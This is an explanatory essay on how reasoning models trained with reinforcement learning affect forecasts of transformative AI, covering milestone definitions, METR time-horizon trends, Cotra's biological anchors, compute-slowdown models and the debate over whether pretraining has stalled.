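# How the shift toward reasoning models changes forecasts of transformative AI

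## What is a reasoning model, and what does a timeline forecast predict?

Forecasts of transformative AI try to predict when artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Until 2024, most of them were based on the fact that language models got better as companies trained larger ones on more text. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had trained it to do this by rewarding it for success, a method called reinforcement learning. Such systems are now called reasoning models, and much of the progress since then has come from training them this way and letting them think for longer. How this changes a forecast depends partly on what the forecast is about.

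### What the dates refer to

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level. Forecasters usually quote the median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level.

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) roughly defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gives a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways. The system could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could do the tasks that account for most full-time jobs, or for more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or it could be an AI-centred technology,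 such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly. The rough definition concerns AI's effect on the world, while the detailed one mostly concerns its abilities, and Karnofsky grants that neither strictly implies the other. Under either definition, a system can be transformative while lacking many human abilities, for instance if all it does is greatly speed up science.

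No test result can settle whether an AI's impact matches that of the industrial revolution, so most forecasters predict a more measurable milestone instead. Metaculus, an online platform that pools its users' forecasts, has two well-known questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI with the general abilities of a person. The easier one began as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and now asks about "weakly general" AI. It requires a single system that passes a fairly lenient Turing test, handles a test of common-sense language, scores at the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and learns an old Atari game from under 100 hours of play. The harder question has four conditions, which Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* copies in part from the Metaculus site. They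 include a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, 90% accuracy on a large set of exam questions, and the robotic ability to assemble a model car from instructions. One 2026 snapshot of the Metaculus question list put the median at September 2027 for the easier question and November 2030 for the harder one, a gap of more than three years, although the two questions had about the same number of forecasters.

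80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 2025 review by a careers charity, calls the harder definition too strict because it includes robotics, where progress has been slower. OpenAI reported that o1 had already scored 90.8% on the exam questions in 2024, but better mathematics does little to help a system assemble a model car. Rapid progress in reasoning could therefore leave the forecast date for this definition more or less unchanged.

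Other groups forecast when AI development itself will be automated. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI Futures Project, a small research group funded by donations, forecasts an "Automated Coder", which means full automation of coding. This milestone is reached when an AI company that removed all its human coders would move as fast as one that had only human coders and no AI. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has a wider target, since research and development (R&D) includes more than coding. On the note's assumptions, if AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), which is tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. The model approaches full automation but never reaches it, so it cannot produce a date for 100% with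 any inputs.

Some forecasts instead predict when a model will reach a time horizon of one month. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of roughly five hours, which refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long the model runs.

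The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, measures AI progress but is seldom what a timeline forecast predicts. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, so it can track progress across models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. A score of 160, for example, doesn't correspond to any particular ability, so a forecaster who wants a date for TAI must still decide which score would be enough.

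Because forecasts target such different events, two forecasters can give different dates without disagreeing about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to measurably affect society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors, so the lag may be much shorter for AI, but forecasters need to estimate it to turn a date for an automated coder into a date for TAI.

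Forecasts also differ partly because of how questions are worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. They take the second to require economic deployment as well as capability, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap. They also note that rephrasing a question within one definition can shift answers by ten to 15 years.

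### Three places to spend compute

Developers can spend computation, or "compute", on a language model at three points. Pretraining comes first and has historically used the most. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge body of data, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the predictions would have been slightly better. The result is a base model. Later, in reasoning training, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check and rewards correct answers. Inference means running the finished model, and inference compute is the compute used each time it runs.

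How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both? There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5. Each count includes the 66 numbers divisible by both, so subtracting 66 from each gives 333 + 200 − 132 = 401.

A base model is trained to continue text with whatever is likely to come next. Textbooks contain many exercises like this one without the last clause, and the right answer to those is 467, because the shared numbers are subtracted only once. So a base model may well answer 467 immediately. Asking it to go step by step helps a little, but in a 2025 essay on reasoning models, Epoch AI describes sharply diminishing returns from prompting alone as the chains of reasoning get longer.

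In reasoning training, the model attempts the problem many times, say sixteen, and each attempt consists of reasoning that ends in a number. Suppose four attempts end in 401, the correct answer. A program compares each final number with the stored answer and rewards those four, and the training procedure then changes the model's parameters to make similar reasoning more likely. At least for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the reward depended only on the final answer, according to Epoch AI. An attempt that reached 401 through two errors that cancelled out would have received the same reward as one with no errors. Over many problems, though, training strengthens habits that tend to produce right answers, such as splitting a hard step into easier ones, catching a mistake, and dropping an approach that isn't working. If all sixteen attempts fail, there is nothing to reinforce,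 so the method needs a base model that already succeeds now and then.

After training, a user gives the model the problem, and there is no longer a checker or a reward. The model writes perhaps a thousand words of working and then the answer, 401. It has to run once for every word or fragment of a word, so the working takes hundreds of times as much computation as writing the answer alone. Someone has to pay for that computation every time a question is asked, even a repeated one.

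### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

A developer pays for reasoning training once, but pays for longer thinking every time someone asks the model a question. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1's reasoning training cost about $1 million, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining one model. Spread over 100 million questions, $1 million is one cent per question, and over 10 billion questions it is a hundredth of a cent. If the developer instead got the same improvement by letting the model think longer, at one extra cent per question, the added cost would be $1 million for 100 million questions and $100 million for 10 billion.

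The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Epoch AI quotes, likens the older pattern of AI costs to software, with large costs up front and low costs per extra customer. He argues that moving compute into inference would disrupt this pattern. Epoch AI expects spending on development and spending on users to stay roughly in balance, but admits that this is a guess. Training and inference also overlap. Reasoning training involves generating enormous numbers of attempts, which is inference inside the company, and the successful attempts can serve as training data for later models. The chips do much the same work when a customer asks a question, but the company pays for its own attempts once and can spread the cost over every later use.

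### A straight line on a logarithmic axis

Charts of performance against compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems with 1 unit of compute, 50% with 10 units, 60% with 100 and 70% with 1,000. On such an axis the four points lie on a straight line, with the formula

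accuracy = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(compute).

Each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points along the line, so the first ten-point gain takes 9 extra units of compute and the last takes 900. When a model reaches a given score depends on how fast compute grows. A developer who can multiply compute by ten every year gains ten points a year, while one who can only double it gains about three, since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3. A forecaster who has the curve exactly right can still miss the date by years if they misjudge how fast compute will grow.

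OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, contained two charts of this kind. Both showed accuracy on the AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart, and with the time the model spent thinking before it answered in the other. OpenAI didn't put amounts of compute on the axes, and these probably differ greatly between the two charts. A company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training and stay in business, as a commenter on the forum post *o1 a technical primer* pointed out, but hardly anyone would pay that much for one answer.

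GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved 9.3% of the AIME problems with a single attempt (the text of the announcement gives 12%) and 13.4% when the most common answer among 64 attempts was used. o1 solved 74% with a single attempt, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a separately trained scoring function chose among 1,000. Extra attempts alone therefore did not bring the older model close to o1. But a single attempt by o1 already included a long chain of thought, so we cannot tell from these scores how much of the gap came from the training and how much from the extra thinking.

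o1 did not improve at everything. In OpenAI's tests, human raters strongly preferred the preview version for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some tasks with ordinary language. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reported only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles designed to resist memorised answers.

### Two readings

The simplest hopeful account is that developers added a new source of progress to the one they had. Reasoning training had cost little so far, as the estimate for R1 suggests, and Epoch AI expected much better results once companies raised those budgets by another few factors of ten. OpenAI said the limits on scaling reasoning training differ substantially from the limits on scaling pretraining.

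On the other account, reasoning models made up for slowing gains from pretraining. Ord raised the possibility that pretraining was nearing its limits and that companies were turning to longer thinking because larger base models no longer brought enough improvement. If so, a forecaster who had already counted on continued gains from pretraining should not add the gains from reasoning on top of that trend. The o1 charts fit both accounts because they show the gains from spending on reasoning, but not the gains the same money would have produced in pretraining.

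## How does a change in the source of progress move a forecast date?

A new source of progress moves a forecast date only if it changes how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving, or how capable it must become to be transformative. If reasoning models have only offset slowing gains from pretraining, forecasters who extrapolated the overall trend can keep their dates.

### Four effects on a date

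Time horizons are convenient for calculating how far a forecast date moves because they have tended to double at regular intervals. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project estimates that it has doubled about every four months since companies began scaling up reinforcement learning.

For example, going from a model with a 16-hour horizon to one with a 2,000-hour horizon (about a year's work for one person) is a 125-fold increase, or roughly seven doublings. That would take 49 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 28 months if it doubles every four.

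If a new training method adds two doublings at once and the trend then continues as before, the remaining five doublings take 35 months at the slower rate, so the forecast date moves 14 months earlier. If the method instead permanently shortens each doubling to four months, the date moves 21 months earlier. If doublings take four months for only the first year, that year yields three of the seven, and the other four take 28 months at the slower rate. The total is then 40 months, which moves the date nine months earlier.

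A horizon of 167 hours, about a month's work, is only 3.4 doublings away, and the same sums come out differently.

| Illustration, starting from 16 hours | Months to a work-month (167 hours) | Months to a work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doublings throughout | 24 | 49 |
| One-off gain of two doublings, then seven-month doublings | 10 | 35 |
| Four-month doublings throughout | 14 | 28 |
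| One year of four-month doublings, then seven-month ones | 15 | 40 |

The one-off gain saves 14 months for either target, and a temporary fast phase saves nine. A lasting faster rate saves more time for more distant targets, because it shortens every doubling by three months. It saves ten months for the work-month and 21 for the work-year. Whether the fast phase lasts therefore changes the work-month forecast by only about a month, but the work-year forecast by a year.

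These effects are hard to tell apart early on. A one-off gain of about 1.3 doublings, added to a year of the old trend, also produces three doublings in twelve months. A forecaster who knows only that total can't say whether the remaining four doublings to a work-year will take 16 months or 28.

Kokotajlo leans towards seeing the faster growth as a temporary phase. Reasoning training started as a tiny share of the training budget. A stage that takes 1% of the budget can grow a hundredfold while the total only doubles, but after that it can't grow much faster than the budget itself. In December 2025 he therefore expected horizon growth to fall back towards its long-run average. He also noticed that progress on other benchmarks had sped up along with progress on METR's, which fits a general boost from reinforcement learning better than a special property of time horizons.

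Progress may not return to the old rate by default, though. Companies have scaled up pretraining, then training on human ratings, then reinforcement learning for agents, then inference, as described in METR's research note, and one or two more such methods could keep progress going. If the long-run trend is made up of fast phases like these, returning to it depends on somebody finding the next method, and if nobody does, growth could drop below the old rate.

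The fourth effect is a change in what the target requires. Kokotajlo is unsure whether an Automated Coder needs a one-month horizon at 80% reliability or a horizon of 100 years. The second is 1,200 times the first, and the roughly ten doublings between them would take six years at the slower rate or nearly three and a half at the faster one. Reasoning models could raise or lower the requirement. If training on checkable problems raises scores on METR's tasks more than it raises ability in messier work, a given horizon indicates less practical ability than it used to, and the required horizon gets longer. If long reasoning lets a model split a month-long project into pieces it can already handle, a shorter horizon might be enough.

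### Dates from training compute

Before there were time horizons to extrapolate, the most detailed forecasts started from the computation needed for training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a guide to how much a transformative model would need. For most of her hypotheses the requirement follows from one formula:

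training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second (say, three or four words of text). P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size. A data point is enough experience to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse, and H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how many subjective seconds of experience that takes. H is unrelated to METR's time horizon.

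Cotra works through the small case of a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. She assumes 10¹¹ operations per subjective second, 3 billion parameters and an effective horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which she priced at $200 million in 2020.

For a transformative model, Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P on about 3 × 10¹⁴. She considered values of H from one second to several years plausible. Because H multiplies everything else, a tenfold longer horizon means tenfold more compute. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of the report, gives central values of about 10³² operations for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium ones and 10³⁷ for long ones. Cotra put 65% of her weight on these three cases. She put another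 25% on estimates based on the computation in a human lifetime, the information in the genome, and the computation done over evolution since the first neurons. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all of these estimates were too low.

To turn a computation requirement into a date, she projected when a developer could afford it. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these trends raise what a developer can afford by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or tenfold every two and a half years. While these trends hold, the gap of five orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon cases amounts to about 13 years. Her median forecast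 for TAI was about 2050.

Cotra wrote four years before o1, but one passage comes close to describing how reasoning models work. She suggested that researchers might train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a complex decision, and then train the model to imitate the result of that slow process directly. This would turn a problem that seemed to have a long effective horizon into one with a short horizon. In her framework, this changes what the target requires, and going from the medium-horizon case to the short-horizon case divides that requirement by 300.

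Reasoning training also pushes the forecast date later by lengthening the effective horizon. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the model gets one signal per attempt, however long the attempt is. At three or four words per subjective second, a thousand words of reasoning take about five minutes, which is still in Cotra's short range, but a hundred thousand take about eight hours, which is in her medium range. The longer horizon matters less if the model could already learn most of what it needs from short stretches of text. In a toy calculation, Cotra averages the effective horizon over all the skills to be learned. If 99% of them have a horizon of 1 step and 1% have a horizon of 10,000, the average is only about 101. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota reached strong play with an effective horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

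Her formula has no term for letting a trained model think longer. The comparison with the brain fixes F, and extra thinking only uses more subjective seconds. So if longer thinking can stand in for a larger model, the formula overstates how much training TAI needs, and it doesn't estimate what TAI would then cost to run.

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that Cotra's premises were impressively right but her date was twenty years too late. TAI hasn't arrived, so the judgment about her date depends on the shorter forecasts of 2026 being correct. The rate of growth can explain much of such a gap. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies yearly hardware improvements of 1.5× by investment growth of 2.5× and algorithmic progress of 3×, and rounds the product, 11.25, down to 10. At that rate, the five orders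 of magnitude between Cotra's short and long cases take five years instead of 13.

The tenfold growth here is in effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. A forecaster can count reasoning training as part of the efficiency gain. If reinforcement learning improves a model as much as a pretraining run ten times as large would have, the forecaster can record a tenfold gain in efficiency. This method works well enough for past progress, but a forecaster can't use it to tell whether the gain will happen again next year.

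Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 kept Cotra's way of setting the requirement and added a feedback loop. As AI Futures Project describes it, the model splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and uses an estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20%. As the automated share rises, more effort goes into research. This improves software efficiency, with diminishing returns, which raises effective compute again. With Davidson's original settings, the model gave 2040 for AGI. Compute and algorithms then grew faster than he had assumed, and updating only the growth rates moves the date about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

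### Dates from the time horizon

The AI Futures Model bases its forecast on a trend in what AI systems can do, instead of a comparison with the brain. The forecasters start by extending METR's trend until it reaches the horizon they guess an Automated Coder would need, which gives a date. They then adjust for three possibilities that this extrapolation leaves out. Compute, staff and data may grow more slowly, which would slow the trend. AI may also speed up its own development, and later doublings of the horizon may be easier than earlier ones, either of which would speed up the trend.

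The argument for easier doublings is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months. This barely changes the dates for nearby targets but affects distant ones more. Starting again from 16 hours, the horizon reaches a work-month after 21 months instead of 24, and a work-year after about 37 instead of 49.

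Small differences in this assumption can therefore produce large differences in the date. According to METR's note, the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier or harder could on its own move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In Kokotajlo's runs, replacing accelerating growth with steady exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he kept growth steady but set the doubling time to four months, the pace of the reasoning era, it arrived in 2030. So, given his other settings, the date changes by four years depending on whether that pace lasts.

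In this model, reasoning training mainly appears as a steeper trend, and the modeller must decide how much of that steepness to project forward. The rest of the model resembles Davidson's. Effective compute determines how much coding AI can do, automated coding speeds up experiments, and experiments improve software. Two stages follow the Automated Coder. In one, AI matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and in the other, it improves itself without human researchers. AI Futures Project estimates the requirement from benchmarks but still relies on compute, although software accounts for the majority of progress towards AGI in most of its simulations.

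METR's note, by Thomas Kwa, cuts the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model down to eight and drops the time horizon altogether. The share of AI research that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

C is compute, S is software efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and v sets how steep the curve is. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 73% requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so this factor could be anywhere from 4.5 to 67. When 1/v is above 3.6, which makes the factor more than 37, his median date for 99% automation slips to 2036. The amount of effective compute needed to reach the target depends largely on v, which no benchmark measures directly.

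Kwa's model accounts for reasoning methods through his assumption that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. If part of that growth was temporary, the model's starting rate is too high. Kwa calls his parameters basically educated guesses, and he doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to compare influential models systematically with what happens, which can only begin now for Kwa's model.

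### If compute growth slows

A forecast can also change because the old trend's fuel runs short. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what happens to the time horizon if companies can't keep expanding compute at the rate of recent years. Their answer follows from two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon at 50% reliability, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so that A × C is effective compute. They leave F open, requiring only that it be smooth. The second equation describes where better algorithms come from:

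dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. A larger λ means experiments yield more progress, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster as algorithms advance. Researchers don't appear in the equation, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the bottleneck.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can only hold steady if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. In the long run, then,

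growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

With compute growing as fast as it has been, half of any departure from this balance disappears within months, so they ignore the transition.

The first equation implies that

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research and development compute. Both grow at the same rate as the total, and the equations combine into

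growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of (C + E).

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If ε stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute then grew half as fast, a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months. Algorithmic progress would not make up for the slowdown, because in this model algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows.

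#### The test on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models built with the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which come in several sizes with little change in method between them. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

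Across 30 data points, a single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks (R² = 0.906). The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the amount an ideally balanced training run would have needed for the same result, the R² rose to 0.949. They estimate ε at about 0.45, which means that with fixed algorithms, ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

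They call this broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it rests on two model families and some of the flattening remains. A curve with diminishing returns fits slightly better still, with an R² of 0.972. Neither family consists of reasoning models, so the test covers only the scaling of ordinary training. We can't infer from it whether a tenfold increase in reasoning training has the same effect on the horizon.

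#### The delays

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at about the old rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability is then 2033, compared with 2029 under a simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than under the simple extrapolation.

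Requiring higher reliability lengthens the delay because the target is further away. A model's horizon is shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more doublings remain when growth in compute slows, and each of those takes longer. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives only about two years late, but that delay grows to seven years under the curve that allows for diminishing returns. If returns do diminish, the main results are therefore best read as a lower bound on the delay.

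### What the compute argument leaves out

The derivation depends on a steady trend in the horizon. If the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four after 2024 without a matching acceleration in compute, the old ratio between horizon growth and compute growth no longer held. Reasoning training may have temporarily raised A faster than the long-run equation allows, in which case the old ratio should return when that phase ends. Or it may have permanently raised the gain from each unit of compute, in which case the forecast delays are based on too slow a trend. The data that Whitfill and colleagues used can't distinguish between these cases, and the forecast depends on which is right.

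They also left inference compute out of both the equations and the data on OpenAI's spending. Some of the past growth in horizons may have come from models thinking longer on each task. If, for illustration, one doubling in every four came from longer thinking, and companies couldn't keep lengthening it, a seven-month doubling time would rise to more than nine months even with no slowdown in research compute. If companies could keep lengthening it after growth in research compute slows, the horizon would grow faster than the proportional rule allows. Customers and researchers also compete for the same chips, so heavy use of long reasoning could slow the growth of research compute.

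The model leaves out AI labour, which is the omission that could affect its forecast most. It treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, so AI systems that do more of the research can't speed it up. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only feedback loop. Their forecast therefore holds only until such a loop begins, if one ever does. In an appendix they add human researchers, using an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research. In that version, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

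That small correction makes the assumption look safer than it is, because the 1.6 figure is for human hiring. Their formula also shows how fast research labour, whether human or AI, would have to grow to cancel the slowdown. If compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year and its growth rate halved, labour would need to grow about 5.5-fold a year. Human hiring could not come close to that, but AI labour might grow that fast. METR's note gives labour much less weight, between 12% and 35%, and even at 35%, labour would have to grow almost 29-fold a year. Whether automated researchers could make up for scarce compute therefore depends heavily on labour's weight, which current estimates put anywhere from about one-eighth to two-thirds.

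Genewein and colleagues instead assume that if investment stopped growing, hardware would still improve by 1.5× a year and algorithms by 3×. They conclude that the cost of running today's AI would still fall at least fourfold a year. Their calculation covers existing abilities, not new ones. If algorithms at the frontier also kept their own pace, the growth rate of effective compute would fall by a little over a third, and a seven-month doubling time would become about 11 months. If algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the doubling time would become about 23 months.

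### Later compute projections

Later projections also have compute growth slowing around 2030, but they differ on how fast it grows until then. In February 2026 Kwa assumed growth of 2.6× a year until 2029 and about 2× in 2030, falling gradually to 1.25× by 2058. Genewein and colleagues' hardware and investment trends multiply to 3.75× a year, and they think the overall pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade. Whitfill and colleagues track one company's research compute, while Genewein and colleagues describe the industry, so these figures don't all measure the same thing.

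Whitfill and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so as a rule of thumb, the horizon doubles whenever compute does. On Kwa's path, that means a doubling about every nine months until 2029, which is already slower than the historical seven. The doubling time then rises to 12 months in 2030 and three years by the late 2050s.

Kwa nevertheless gets 99% automation of AI research by mid-2032 from these same compute figures. This is partly because his target is different, but mainly because compute is not the only driver of progress in his model. Human research staff double every year until 2029, and automation adds to their output. His median date also falls only about three years after compute growth begins to slow, which leaves little time for the slowdown to build up. AI Futures Project likewise found that projecting slower growth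 in compute and staff moved its date for a superhuman coder by only about a year.

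## Has pretraining stopped driving progress?

Compute can keep growing without going into larger pretraining runs. During 2025 a number of people concluded that pretraining was "dead", but they meant at least three different things. Some meant that companies had stopped increasing pretraining compute, and others that the extra compute now brought smaller improvements. Pretraining may also have worked as well as ever while companies found a better use for the money. In that case they can go back to pretraining once the alternative gets expensive. If the returns to pretraining have fallen, more chips won't restore the earlier pace of progress.

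### The case for a stall

Much of the case that pretraining has stopped driving progress rests on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after training it with nearly ten times the compute of GPT-4. The 2025 forum post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* recounts that many people found it underwhelming. OpenAI avoided calling it a frontier model and said within months that it would stop offering it to software developers. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, reportedly involved another large increase in compute and also disappointed. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. He calls this a "big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

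GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. To continue that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pretraining, according to Transformer. Other companies' models followed a similar path. By Epoch AI's count, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period, but the models they produced weren't clearly the best.

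Text is also in limited supply. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a fragment of one:

C = 6 × N × D

C is compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and D is the number of tokens. A long reply beneath the forum post estimates that a model built like GPT-4.5 makes the best use of its compute at about 120 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/120 into the formula gives

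D = √(20 × C).

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the reply's guess for GPT-4.5, would need 100 trillion tokens. The reply predicts that the training systems of 2028 to 2030 will have 120 to 250 times as much compute. The text needed grows with the square root of compute, so it would reach 1,100 to 1,600 trillion tokens. Even if the model trained on each token five times, its developer would need 220 to 320 trillion different tokens. DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K2, another Chinese model, each trained on about 15 trillion.

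The most useful text is likely to run out first. Once a company has used every book and scientific paper it can get, the next trillion tokens come from lower-quality text. Developers can add to the supply by having models write new text. A shortage would reduce what additional compute achieves, although companies could still buy more of it.

### A better use for the next dollar

GPT-5's smaller training run can be explained without any fall in the returns from pretraining. Until reasoning models appeared, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which covers all the later stages, including reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that with the new methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. A company that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training would need another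 $400 million to triple the first, but only another $4 million to triple the second. It would therefore make sense for the company to spend its next dollar on post-training, even if pretraining works as well as before.

Epoch AI also estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and still match the earlier performance. The company in this example could then spend $22 million instead of $202 million. Epoch AI describes the tenfold figure as rough and based on limited data, and the figure varies by benchmark.

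OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't mainly because it was short of time. Post-training requires many experiments, which take longer with a larger model. It also requires a lot of purpose-made data, which takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

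OpenAI's overall use of compute kept growing. Epoch AI, working from projections by The Information, estimates that the company's spending on research compute was about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if its experiments are included. A forecaster who looks only at the final training run would see compute fall in 2025 and miss this growth.

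Post-training's price advantage shrinks as spending on it grows. If a company spends $200 million on each stage, tripling either one costs another $400 million. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected that tripling post-training would soon cost about as much as tripling the whole training budget, so post-training probably couldn't keep growing at its recent rate for much more than a year. It also thought that total training compute would then probably return to its old trend, and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so an estimate of its training compute would test this forecast. Epoch AI said it could be wrong, for instance if good text or good reinforcement learning tasks were scarcer than it thought.

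### Was GPT-4.5 a disappointment?

Whether GPT-4.5 shows falling returns depends on how much improvement one expected from ten times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is only half the step between earlier GPT generations. In *Pre-training isn’t dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated the expected improvement using Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. If Meta's methods improved little in that time, as tmychow assumes, the differences between the models show roughly how compute alone affects benchmark scores. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the score predicted by extending the Llama trend from GPT-4.

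This is decent evidence against a collapse in returns, though it doesn't rule out a milder decline. OpenAI surely improved its data and algorithms in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which should have lifted GPT-4.5 above a trend based on compute alone. If it only matched the trend, the compute may have contributed a little less than we would estimate from the Llama models.

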